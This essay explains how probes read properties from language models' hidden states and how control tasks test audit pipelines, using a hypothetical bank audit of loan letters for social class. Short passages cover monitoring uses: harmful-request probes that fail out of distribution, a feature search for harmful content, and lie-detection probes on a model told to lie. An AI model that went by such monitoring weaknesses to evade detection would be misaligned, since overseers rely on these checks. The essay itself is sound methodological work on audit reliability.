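# Control Tasks from Other Domains as Checks on Probes of Language Models' Internal Representations

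## Probes, hidden states and the verdicts of an audit

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and most of what it computes to make a prediction never appears in its output. Interpretability research studies this internal computation. One of its most common tools is the probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property of a text, such as its topic or its writer's age, from the numbers inside the model. An interpretability audit uses probes to reach a verdict on whether the model represents the property. Auditors can check this procedure with a control task from another domain, which means running it on a different property in a different kind of text, where they already know the right answer. What auditors can learn from it depends on what probes measure and how they go wrong.

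### Hidden states, probes and scores

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, each list has 5,120 entries, none of which is labeled. Because the layers pass information between tokens, the hidden state of a text's last token can contain some information about everything before it.

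To train a probe, researchers run labelled texts through the model and save a hidden state *h* for each. A linear probe multiplies every entry of *h* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to make the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, while the language model stays fixed. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe succeeds if the hidden states of texts with the property tend to lie further along it than those of texts without the property.

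A probe with 5,120 weights can fit almost any set of labels on a few hundred training texts, so only its score on held-out texts counts. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained on 80 percent of their conversations and scored on the other 20 percent. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, used cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, trained on four and scored the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been scored. They also kept all sentences with the same wording around the demographic term in the same part, so that near-copies of training sentences could not raise a probe's score.

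Many audits report the score as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Suppose three positive texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two negative texts score 0.5 and 0.2. The positive text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC is not inflated when a probe always names the more common class. If nine texts in ten belong to one class, that strategy is 90 percent accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

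A useless probe rarely scores exactly 0.5 on a finite sample. If a probe is fixed in advance and tested on n₊ positive and n₋ negative held-out texts, the standard deviation of chance scores is √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊n₋)), which is 0.058 for 50 texts of each kind and 0.033 for 150 of each.

### The parts of a pipeline

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score alone is not enough to tell, because it depends on the probe and the dataset as much as on the model. An auditor has to choose a whole pipeline: the texts and their labels, the token position and layer at which to read hidden states, the pooling (how to combine many tokens into one vector), the normalisation, the probe, and the statistical test that turns a score into a verdict. Any of these steps can fail without an error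 message. For example, software will fit a probe to the wrong layer, or to labels shifted down by one row, and still return a believable score.

The choice of texts can distort an audit's verdict the most, because a probe's accuracy on data like its training set may not reveal how badly it does on other data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a probe meant to detect harmful requests, trained on a small model from Google, reached 98.8 percent accuracy on data like its training set but only 7.5 percent on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

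Token position seems to matter less in some settings. Chen and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-Chat-13B represents facts about its users, including their socioeconomic status. They added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, in which the chatbot begins to say what it thinks the user's status is, and probed the hidden state of that sentence's last token. Their best accuracy was 0.97, while probes that read the end of the user's last message reached 0.95. But these conversations were rich in clues, and a property that the text barely hints at might well be detectable only where something prompts the model for it.

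Hai and Li probed every layer of two older models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, for four demographic attributes, on data in which only 30 percent of sentences mentioned the attribute. The last layer was never the best. Probing the best layer instead raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.06, and in five of the eight combinations of model and attribute, the best layer was the first or second. Their standard protocol probes the middle layer, a common default, which suggests that a reasonable choice of layer can easily miss some of the signal.

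Pooling and normalisation attract less attention. Many pipelines pool by averaging the hidden states of all tokens in a text. In a 400-token letter, a telling phrase of four tokens contributes a hundredth of the average, unless the model has already spread the phrase's content to other tokens. Normalisation usually means rescaling each entry of the hidden state to the same mean and spread. Without it, a few entries with very large values can dominate the fit.

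Hai and Li also checked the test itself by running their full procedure on pure noise, where a test at the usual 5 percent level should produce a finding in one run out of twenty. An earlier version of their test produced one in 22 to 37 percent of runs, an error that no single audit would have revealed. It had split one sample five different ways and wrongly treated the five scores as independent measurements. Widening the margin for chance brought the rate back below 5 percent in every valid configuration.

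### Decodable, learned, used

"The model represents social class" can mean at least three things, and audits tend to run them together.

The weakest reading of a probe result is that the property can be decoded, meaning that a probe predicts it from hidden states better than a suitable baseline does. A probe score bears directly only on this claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, accepts probing as evidence that information is present, but not that the model acts on it.

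A probe's success does not by itself support the stronger reading, that training put the property in the hidden states. Hidden states depend on the input words even in an untrained network, so a probe can often recover the words and work from those. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test of this with sentiment in film reviews. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, beat guessing by a wide margin. The researchers then refitted the probes on 100 copies of the network with random weights, and they could not distinguish the trained model's score from the copies' scores at any layer. Beating chance was therefore no evidence that BERT had learned something about sentiment. It may still have done so, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

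The strongest reading is that the model uses the property when it produces an answer, and this is usually the reading that people outside the field care about. But a model may not use a property that a probe can decode. *It's How You Ask* (2026) decoded the gender of the name at the foot of a message with an accuracy of up to 0.717, yet changing the name had no effect on the model's replies. Researchers test for use by intervening. Chen and colleagues pushed the hidden states along a probe's direction while the model was answering, towards high or low status. GPT-4, acting as judge, matched the altered answers to the intended status for 28 or 29 of 30 questions, depending on the type of probe. In one case, the chatbot had offered direct flights to Hawaii, but after a push towards low status it said there were none.

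If steering a model along a probe's direction changes its answers, that is good evidence that the direction can affect them, but weaker evidence that the model relies on it without steering. Deleting the direction to see what breaks can also mislead. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that the deletion leaves behind much of what the probe had read, so researchers should train a new probe after the deletion before concluding whether the model needed that information. If behaviour stays the same after a deletion, the model may also hold the information in a second place.

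If the hidden states contained no trace of a property, training could not have put it there and the model could not use it. A sound negative verdict on whether the property is present would therefore settle all three claims at once. This makes a negative verdict attractive to an auditor, but a wrong one could mislead the auditor about all three.

### Two ways to be wrong

A positive verdict can be false because a flexible enough probe can memorise the labels or compute the property itself. Researchers often refit the probe on random labels to measure how well it performs by memorisation alone. A positive verdict can also be false because of a confound, which is some other feature of the text that varies with the label.

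The study of user status shows how hard it is to rule out that a probe is merely picking up the input text. Chen and colleagues had no real conversations with known users, so they asked language models to play users of lower, middle or upper status and labelled each conversation accordingly. Probe accuracy generally rose from layer to layer, which they took as a sign that the probe was doing more than picking up the raw text. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes a stricter comparison, which first measures how well the input text alone predicts the property and then credits the hidden states only with what they add. In four well-known probing studies, including one on user demographics, some claims held up under this comparison, while the text itself largely explained others. Rising accuracy across layers is no substitute for this comparison, because it shows that status becomes easier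 for a linear probe to read in later layers, but not how well a classifier could have done from the words alone. The probe's score of 0.97 therefore cannot by itself establish that the model represents status, though the interventions give some independent reason to think it does.

An audit can wrongly conclude that a property is absent because its pipeline was unable to detect it. Belinkov quotes studies from 2017 and 2018 that took a low probe score to mean the property was absent from the representation, or at least not there in a useful form. Later work is more careful. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe can miss structure that is present but not linear, and *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a failure applies only to the place where the researchers chose to look. Barez and colleagues list "not encoded, because accuracy was low"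 among the inferences that probing does not justify.

An audit can also miss what a model represents because of the sentences it uses, not just because of the probe or its location. Hai and Li imagine an auditor who wants to certify that a model holds no gender stereotypes. On paired sentences that differ only in a word such as "he" or "she", her probe has an AUC of 1.0. On a realistic corpus, where about 70% of sentences mention no demographic attribute, the same probe on the same model gets 0.70. On a hundred sentences with even fewer demographic words, it gets 0.55, less than one standard deviation from chance. An auditor who had only the last result could easily have concluded that the model held no gender stereotypes.

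### The loan letters

In a hypothetical case that combines these difficulties, a bank plans to have a language model draft assessments of loan applications, and it hires an auditor to find out whether the model represents applicants' social class. The worry is realistic, and Chen and colleagues give loan approvals as one reason for studying user attributes.

The auditor collects 300 letters, 150 from applicants with a working-class background and 150 from applicants with a middle-class one. She takes the class labels from a separate questionnaire. The letters deal with sums, dates and repayment plans, and she finds only about fifteen that give any sign of the writer's class, such as the name of a boarding school or a mention of a father's job at the docks. In the role-played conversations, by contrast, GPT-4 could recover the assigned status 95 percent of the time.

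Her pipeline is conventional. She takes hidden states from the middle layer, averages them over the tokens of each letter, rescales every entry, fits a linear probe, scores it by five-fold cross-validation, and tests the AUC against 0.5. Before trusting the result, she would like to check that the same pipeline can detect a signal in other data. She considers using product reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable, with the star ratings as labels. If the pipeline cannot detect sentiment in the reviews, she has reason to suspect a fault in it. If it can, what she should conclude is less obvious, because sentiment is explicit in nearly every review, while the writer's class is explicit in hardly any letter.

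The class probe has an AUC of 0.52. With 150 letters in each group, a probe that had learned nothing would often score as high. The model's hidden states may not encode class, or the probe may have failed to detect it.

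## Control tasks with random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) precisely defined the random-label check for memorisation and introduced a score for it, called selectivity.

### How the control works

The method relies on the difference between a word type, which is a distinct word form such as "run", and a word token, which is one occurrence of it. For each type in the vocabulary, the researchers draw one label at random from the labels of the real task. Every token of that type then gets that label, whatever the sentence. They train a fresh probe on these labels, score it on held-out text, and subtract:

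selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose the real task is to name each word's part of speech, and the training text is two sentences, "The dogs run" and "A long run tires dogs". In the real labels, "run" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second. In the control, the random draw might label "run" a determiner in both sentences, "dogs" a verb, and "a" and "long" nouns. The test sentence is "Dogs run a long race".

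A probe could get all five words right on the real task. "Race" did not occur in its training data, but the word's hidden state contains some of the context, and a word that follows "a long" is usually a noun. On the control task, the probe can memorize labels for at most the four words that occurred in training, so it can get "race" right only by chance. If it memorizes all four labels and gets "race" wrong, its control accuracy is 80 percent and its selectivity is 20 points. A smaller probe that also gets all five words right on the real task, but memorizes only two of the random labels and gets the other three wrong, has a selectivity of 60 points.

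The example also shows that a probe's control accuracy cannot exceed the share of test tokens whose type occurred in training, plus whatever the probe gains by guessing on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang drew their random tags in proportion to the frequencies of the real ones. They built another control for the task of finding each word's grammatical head, the word it depends on. In this control, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

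### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, training them on about 40,000 sentences from a hand-annotated corpus. They compared simple probes with small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Finding heads involves pairs of words, so the simple probe for that task was bilinear, the two-input counterpart of a linear probe.

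| Task and probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Grammatical head, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical head, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Grammatical head, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

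For parts of speech, replacing the linear probe with a network of one hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control, so the larger probe had mostly become better at memorising. For grammatical heads, the larger probes were more accurate on the real task, but one of them was even more accurate on the random rules.

Most probes at the time were larger than necessary. When Hewitt and Liang cut the single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, the probe still tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to regularize a probe, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. It lowered the selectivity of the two-layer part-of-speech probe from 4.2 to 3.4.

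### Weak steps in the argument

The argument for selectivity is that a probe's score on the real task is evidence about the hidden states only to the extent that it exceeds the control score. Researchers draw the random labels without reference to the model, so the hidden states cannot contain them. A probe that predicts these labels on held-out text must therefore have stored them in its own weights. Its control accuracy measures its capacity to memorise, which it could also have used on the real task.

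To give "run" its random tag, the probe must learn which tag was assigned to "run" and identify which hidden states belong to that word. The hidden states cannot contain the random assignment, but they are the probe's only source of information about which word it is tagging.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested whether control accuracy depends on the probe alone. They gave each distinct word a random tag and trained three kinds of probe on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with randomly reset weights. All three were less accurate on the reset copy, so control accuracy also depended on the model. A linear probe fell from 48.75 to 35.76 percent, and a small neural network fell from 69.58 to 45.71 percent. The third kind of probe, which trains a set of vectors to put in front of the sentence and has the model itself produce the tag, fell from 74.48 to 7.66 percent, barely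 better than always naming the most common tag.

This prompt-based probe would have ranked worst of the three on selectivity, but it learned the least about real parts of speech from the reset copy, scoring 13.14 percent, compared with 38.84 for the linear probe and 47.89 for the neural network. The probe works through the model's own layers, so it is hard to separate from the model, which may partly explain its collapse. The two conventional probes provide clearer evidence, and they still lost 13 and 24 points.

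In Hewitt and Liang's own results, control accuracy also varies with the hidden states. Their linear probe had a control accuracy of 71.2 percent on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 percent on its second, although its real accuracy was almost the same (97.2 and 96.6 percent). They inferred that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe that does well there probably relies on it less. This is a sensible reading, but it implies that the control measures how easily a given probe can recognise words in given hidden states and attach arbitrary labels to them, rather than measuring the probe alone. An auditor can therefore use it to compare two probes on the same layer, but a difference in selectivity between two layers or models is harder to interpret.

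The last step, from what a probe could have done to what it did, is also weak. A selectivity of 4.5 does not mean that the hidden states account for only 4.5 of the 97.3 points. Barez and colleagues say that when selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell what the probe has used, which seems right. They also take high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property itself, which is too strong a conclusion. Suppose that the working-class applicants tended to write shorter loan letters. A probe could then predict class by reading length from the hidden states. Random labels have no relation to length, so the control score would stay low and selectivity would be high even though the probe had found only a confound.

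### Whether memorisation is a fault

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the design of the control. Because each word type has a single label, the control removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control it always has the same label. Because the labels are random, the task also loses most of its resemblance to language. The best solution is a lookup table with no trained weights, which returns a word's label from training, or the most common label if the word is new. If 5 percent of test tokens were new and the most common label were right for 13 percent of those, the table's accuracy would be 1 − 0.05 × 0.87, or about 96 percent. Pimentel and colleagues ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since memorising is also part of how people learn words.

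They also disagree about the purpose of probing, which they define as estimating mutual information. This is the number of bits by which knowing the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the tag T. Any probe q gives a lower bound on it:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone looks at R, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss in bits. A more accurate probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound, so choosing a weaker probe for its selectivity only makes the estimate worse.

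Hewitt and Liang noticed that their larger probe often mistook "Systems", in company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", for a plural proper noun. They suspected that the probe was combining separate signs of plurality and of being a name into a distinction that ELMo's representations did not contain. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe made fewer errors overall, so the simpler probe would mislead researchers more often.

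Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under their definition, if no two sentences produce the same hidden states, a sentence's hidden states contain exactly as much information about its tags as the sentence does. Measured this way, probing cannot reveal anything about a model that the text did not already contain. They accept that many researchers really want to know how easily a property can be extracted, and they leave it to others to define ease.

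They offer a different baseline, which compares the information a probe gets from the hidden states with what it gets from the word alone. For parts of speech, a multilingual version of BERT beat context-free word vectors in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, it provided at most 12 percent more information. Most of what a part-of-speech probe needs is available from the word itself. This result gives Hewitt and Liang's worry some support, though it comes from a critic.

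The objection to penalising memorisation applies most strongly when researchers use selectivity to choose a probe. It applies less to an auditor, who only wants to learn about one model. A probe that acts as a lookup table from words to labels would work on any model whose hidden states reveal the words, so its success is no evidence about the audited model in particular.

### Description length

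Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from hidden states. They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. Their measure, description length, is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels.

If Alice and Bob both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. This is 0.15 bits when *p* is 0.9 and 1 bit when *p* is 0.5. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes about 5.5 bits. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it. Voita and Titov calculate this total in two ways.

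The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [ Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a hidden state, yᵢ is its label, and θ is the probe's weights. α is a distribution over those weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The KL term measures how far β has moved from α, so it is large for a probe that needs many precisely set weights. The remaining term is the code length of the labels.

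With the online code, Alice sends Bob the labels in blocks and never sends the probe's weights. She sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without compression, and both train the same probe on them. She uses the probe to send the next 0.1 percent in fewer bits. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this with larger and larger blocks until Bob has all the labels. If a probe can learn a property from a few examples, the later blocks take few bits.

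Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using the probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is ELMo's word layer, which has no access to context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Variational code, real / random (kbits) | Online code, real / random (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

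At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This supports the complaint about ambiguity, because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag sometimes depends on context that layer 0 lacks. Description length still ranked the tasks as expected, with random tags taking far more bits than real ones at layer 0 and more than five times as many at layer 1. The variational method also removes units that the probe does not need. For real tags at layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in the two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for random tags.

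The measure also depends less on the choice of probe. Across ten probe designs at layer 0, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight, while description length never did. Description length measures effort better than accuracy does, but it does not isolate the probe any more than selectivity does. The description length of the random tags more than doubles between layers 0 and 2, although the tags are the same. A confound that is easy to read from the representation would also have a short description.

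### The character-counting objection

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked whether language models represent how often a letter occurs in a word, such as the number of p's in "apple". Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families mostly answered such questions little better than chance, but linear probes on the hidden state of the word's last token recovered the count with more than 80 percent accuracy at most layers. The researchers ran no random-label control. They argue in an appendix that it does not apply to their design because no word appears in both the training and test sets, so memorising words would not raise a probe's test accuracy.

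They are right about the original control. If no test word occurs in training, no probe, however large, can do better than chance on the control task. Selectivity would then just be accuracy on the real task minus chance, so running the control would add no information.

But they go too far when they conclude that their design rules out memorisation. The training and test sets contain different words, but the models read many words as several tokens, and the two sets can share tokens. "Kindness" in the training set and "sadness" in the test set might both end in a token "ness". A probe could learn that words with this last token have at least two s's, and it would then do well on new words without reading any letters. Datta and colleagues consider words of several tokens especially safe because each combination of tokens is new, but a probe that has learned part of a combination can still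 do better than chance. They also argue that a linear probe has little capacity, although Hewitt and Liang's linear probe memorised enough to reach 71.2 percent accuracy on random tags.

Their probes on single tokens are better evidence, because no token appears in both training and test data, and for one Qwen model accuracy still exceeded 90 percent in the early layers. For whole words, the researchers could settle the question with a modified control that gives each token a random number, labels every word with the sum of its tokens' numbers, and keeps their split by words. The probe's score would then measure how well it can do by memorising parts of words.

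### Random labels in current work

Researchers still use the control on models newer than ELMo and GPT-2, sometimes in its original form. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed twelve linguistic properties through 19 stages in the training of two open models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They judged whether a probe could decode a property by the probe's selectivity rather than its raw score. For properties of word pairs and triples, they assigned a random label to each distinct pair or triple.

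Other researchers design random labels to test for a specific shortcut they suspect. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took hidden states from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They inserted each state into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was right and "failed" if it was wrong. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes predicted these labels for unseen questions with a mean AUC of 0.836 over 25 tasks. But states from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting a state's position in the reasoning.

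They therefore built two controls to test for the effect of position. The first gives every state at a given position the same random label. Probes trained on these labels reached an AUC of 0.615, so position is partly readable from the states. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. Probes trained on the shuffled labels reached only 0.552. The real score was 0.284 higher, which is good evidence that the probes can distinguish states at the same position.

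*Refit the Probe* applies a similar idea to small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. The researchers swapped whole sequences of labels between inputs, so a probe could still use position but nothing else. On the odd-or-even task, control accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the 50 percent achievable from position alone, while the real probes scored at least 99.97 percent.

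Some studies that cite random labels use a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's control. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of individual examples in a three-class task. Average accuracy over 13 models was 33.2 percent, against 69 to 91 percent with the real labels. The paper takes the difference as evidence that the probe is not simply separating arbitrary classes. But when each example has its own random label, no probe can be expected to exceed one-third accuracy on held-out examples, however much it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang's control can detect memorisation only because words recur, so labels learned in training also apply in the test set. Shuffling individual labels can still expose a faulty pipeline, such as one that scores the probe on its own training data.

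*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also shuffles training labels, but it adds a classifier that uses only the surface text. The classifier helps show whether the wording alone gives the label away, which no shuffle can detect.

### Null results

All these controls guard against crediting the hidden states with something the probe did by itself or by a shortcut. They do not guard against concluding that the hidden states lack information they actually contain. Suppose the auditor of the loan letters adds a random-label control to her class probe, which had an AUC of 0.52. Each letter occurs only once, so the control would have an AUC of about 0.5, only 0.02 lower. She could have got the same two numbers if the model represented nothing about class, or if any step of her pipeline had failed. The control cannot distinguish these cases, because the probe should score near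 chance on random labels whether or not the pipeline works.

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a probe for Qwen 2.5 7B on a task about judging causes. Its AUC was 0.524, and its selectivity against the control with one random label per position was −0.021. An auditor might have concluded that recovering and failed states do not differ on this task. But when they averaged the two kinds of state separately for each question, combined the averages into a direction, and rotated the model's hidden state towards it, accuracy rose from 56 to 86 percent. This shows that the hidden states contained usable information, although a single linear probe for the whole task found almost none. It does not prove that the probe had overlooked a signal common to all questions, because each direction came from states already known to produce the right answer to that question.

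*Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses low selectivity to support a claim that information is absent. The study probed models that process both images and text for the answer letters to multiple-choice questions, and its control assigned each question a random letter. Selectivity exceeded 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer, but stayed below 10 at another position, where the model feeds an internal vector back to itself. The paper describes the low score as consistent with a lack of answer-specific structure there, but it is also consistent with a signal that is weak, nonlinear or too hard to learn from the available questions. The high score at the answer position is more reassuring than the random letters, because it shows that the same kind of probe can find answer letters somewhere in the model. The auditor of the loan letters has no such evidence, because she has not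 yet seen her pipeline succeed on any task.

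## What a control from another domain is

The auditor of the loan letters can run her pipeline on product reviews to see whether it finds anything at all. This run is a cross-domain control if she uses the same model and pipeline on a different property in a different kind of text, and if, before she starts, she knows the right answer and has decided what score will count as a pass.

The practice has no settled name or standard protocol, so an account of it has to draw on work on probing, positive controls, statistical power and null models. In probing papers, "control task" usually means relabelled data, as in Hewitt and Liang and, more recently, Mehrafarin and Konstas. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), which trains probes for concepts at every layer of a model, also uses the term for a test of whether a probe stays accurate when it is made smaller. "Cross-domain" often refers to training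 a probe on one domain and testing it on another, which is a different practice. Researchers who run something like a cross-domain control call it a positive control, a benchmark or an instrument gate.

### The conditions

The control has to use the same model as the original probe because models store information in different places. If the auditor ran the reviews through another model, a good score would show that her code works. But the middle layer of the bank's model might still be a poor place to probe, or a few very large entries in its hidden states might dominate the probe's input.

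The control must use the same pipeline as the audit, including the same amount of data. A sentiment probe trained on 50,000 reviews could succeed where one trained on 300 would fail, so she should use 150 favourable and 150 unfavourable reviews. The control must also support the same kind of conclusion as the audit. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and audio that includes physiological measurements, ran its positive controls on each person as well as on the group because it aimed to draw conclusions about individuals. The researchers later calculated that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect, so the individual results were uninformative even though the controls had passed.

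Star ratings show which reviews are favourable, but they don't show whether the model's hidden states represent that difference, as a control requires. The auditor could ask the model to classify the reviews. If it does so correctly, the information must be somewhere in its hidden states, though not necessarily in the middle layer.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why a supposedly known answer needs checking. As a positive control, the researchers removed the direction in a model's activations that should most directly raise its score for a chosen word. This should have harmed the prediction of that word more than predictions elsewhere. Sometimes it did the opposite, so they used the control only in the two arms of the experiment where this happened less than 10 percent of the time. They judged the control's validity by the same score they used to measure detection,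 so the detection rate is conditional on how they chose the arms, as they acknowledge. The auditor would have a similar problem if her only evidence that the model represents sentiment were a high score from her own probe.

The auditor has to set the pass mark before she sees the score, because otherwise she could interpret a middling score either way. If the sentiment probe had an AUC of 0.62, she could call it a success because it was above chance, or a failure because nearly every review states its sentiment outright. With a pass mark of 0.85 set in advance, it would be a failure.

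A control that should find nothing passes if its score falls within a range around 0.5. The width of that range depends on the standard deviation of chance scores, which is 0.033 for 150 texts of each kind. Hai and Li advise multiplying the standard deviation by about 1.4 when the score comes from pooled cross-validation, as hers does. They measured that factor only for their own protocol, but if it also holds for her pipeline, a range of two standard deviations either side of 0.5 runs from about 0.41 to 0.59.

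### Positive and negative controls

A positive control contains the structure, so a sound pipeline should find it. Researchers use one to avoid wrongly concluding that a property is absent. A negative control lacks the structure, so a sound pipeline should find nothing, and researchers use it to avoid the opposite error.

The auditor's class probe had an AUC of only 0.52, so she needs a positive control. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) lacked one. This randomised study tested whether the format of a written theory affects the program a language model builds from it, and found no effect for its first hypothesis. The researchers ruled out two ways their measurements could have hidden an effect, but they concede that they did not measure the smallest effect their method could have found.

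If the class probe had instead scored 0.80, success on the reviews would not have made that score more credible, because a pipeline that accidentally gave the probe the test labels would do well on both the letters and the reviews. The auditor would need a domain where the correct score is near 0.5. Hai and Li's runs on pure noise are a very simple negative control. They exposed a faulty test, but they cannot reveal a confound in real text because they bypass the language model. Neither kind of control can replace the other, since positive controls miss a pipeline that always reports a property and negative controls miss one that never does.

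A positive control can also come from the audited domain itself. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) measures how far directions for moral content overlap with the directions involved in a model's decisions. As a positive control, it also measures each moral direction's overlap with the space formed by the others. This overlap should have been higher than for random directions, but at the token just before OLMo-3-Instruct, an open chat model, begins its reply, the moral directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 0.557 for random ones.

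This happened because the hidden states at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, so random directions that match this variation overlap heavily with almost anything. A low overlap between moral content and the decision was therefore likely whatever the model was doing. A control on product reviews might have missed this problem, because sentiment could still have been readable at the same token. But a control within the audited domain requires structure that researchers already know is there, and the auditor of the loan letters knows of none.

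### Languages before harmful content

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) ran a series of tests that comes close to the definition. They built a system of AI agents that searches a model for features related to a topic. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as French slang.

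One purpose of the system is to find features for harmful content, but nobody has a list of the right ones. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando therefore began with languages, where anyone can check whether the texts that activate a supposed Slavic feature are Slavic. They then ran the same search with identical settings on coding, mathematics and harmful content.

The search first records how strongly each feature responds to each prompt. It then links every prompt to the 15 others with the most similar responses and uses these links to group the prompts. It compares each feature's responses inside and outside a group and keeps the features with a large, statistically significant difference. A language model then screens these features for relevance.

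To test the grouping step, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used 500 prompts in each of 20 languages. They scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for a perfect match with the languages. Their method scored 0.315, while two standard clustering methods scored 0.130 and 0.118. In the search for features of language families, the statistical tests produced 8,353 candidates, and 69 of them passed the screening. The table shows how many features passed in each category, with a dash where they did not search.

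| Category | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic languages | 30 | – | – |
| Romance languages | 18 | – | – |
| Slavic languages | 8 | – | – |
| East Asian languages | 7 | – | – |
| Semitic languages | 6 | – | – |
| Mathematics | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Coding | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmful content | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The language runs meet most of the conditions for a positive control, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had not set a passing score. The runs scored 0.315, which is better than the alternatives but far from a perfect match. In a smaller experiment with 17 languages and 200 prompts in each, the same settings scored only 0.024 and sorted the prompts into 271 groups. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the low score to the smaller dataset. If they are right, an auditor with only 200 prompts per category could not rely on the result from the larger experiment.

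A bigger problem is that the control did not test the pipeline at the layers the safety result depends on. All the language features came from layer 0, where hidden states are still close to the input words, while all the features for harmful content came from layers 8 and 11.

The screening also rejected more than 99 percent of the language candidates. A language model can easily tell whether a text is in a Slavic language, but it may be less reliable at deciding whether a feature represents harmful content or only a topic that often appears alongside it. Identical settings therefore do not make the screening equally difficult in both domains.

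### Transfer tests

A transfer test trains a probe on one domain and applies it unchanged to another. It measures whether the same direction separates the examples in both domains. A cross-domain control trains a new probe on the control domain, because it is meant to test the procedure.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested whether probes for lies transfer between subjects. A small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, gave an honest answer and a lie for each of 12 facts from geography, 12 from science and 12 from history. Nyoma trained a probe on each subject and applied it to the other two, and all six AUCs were 1.000.

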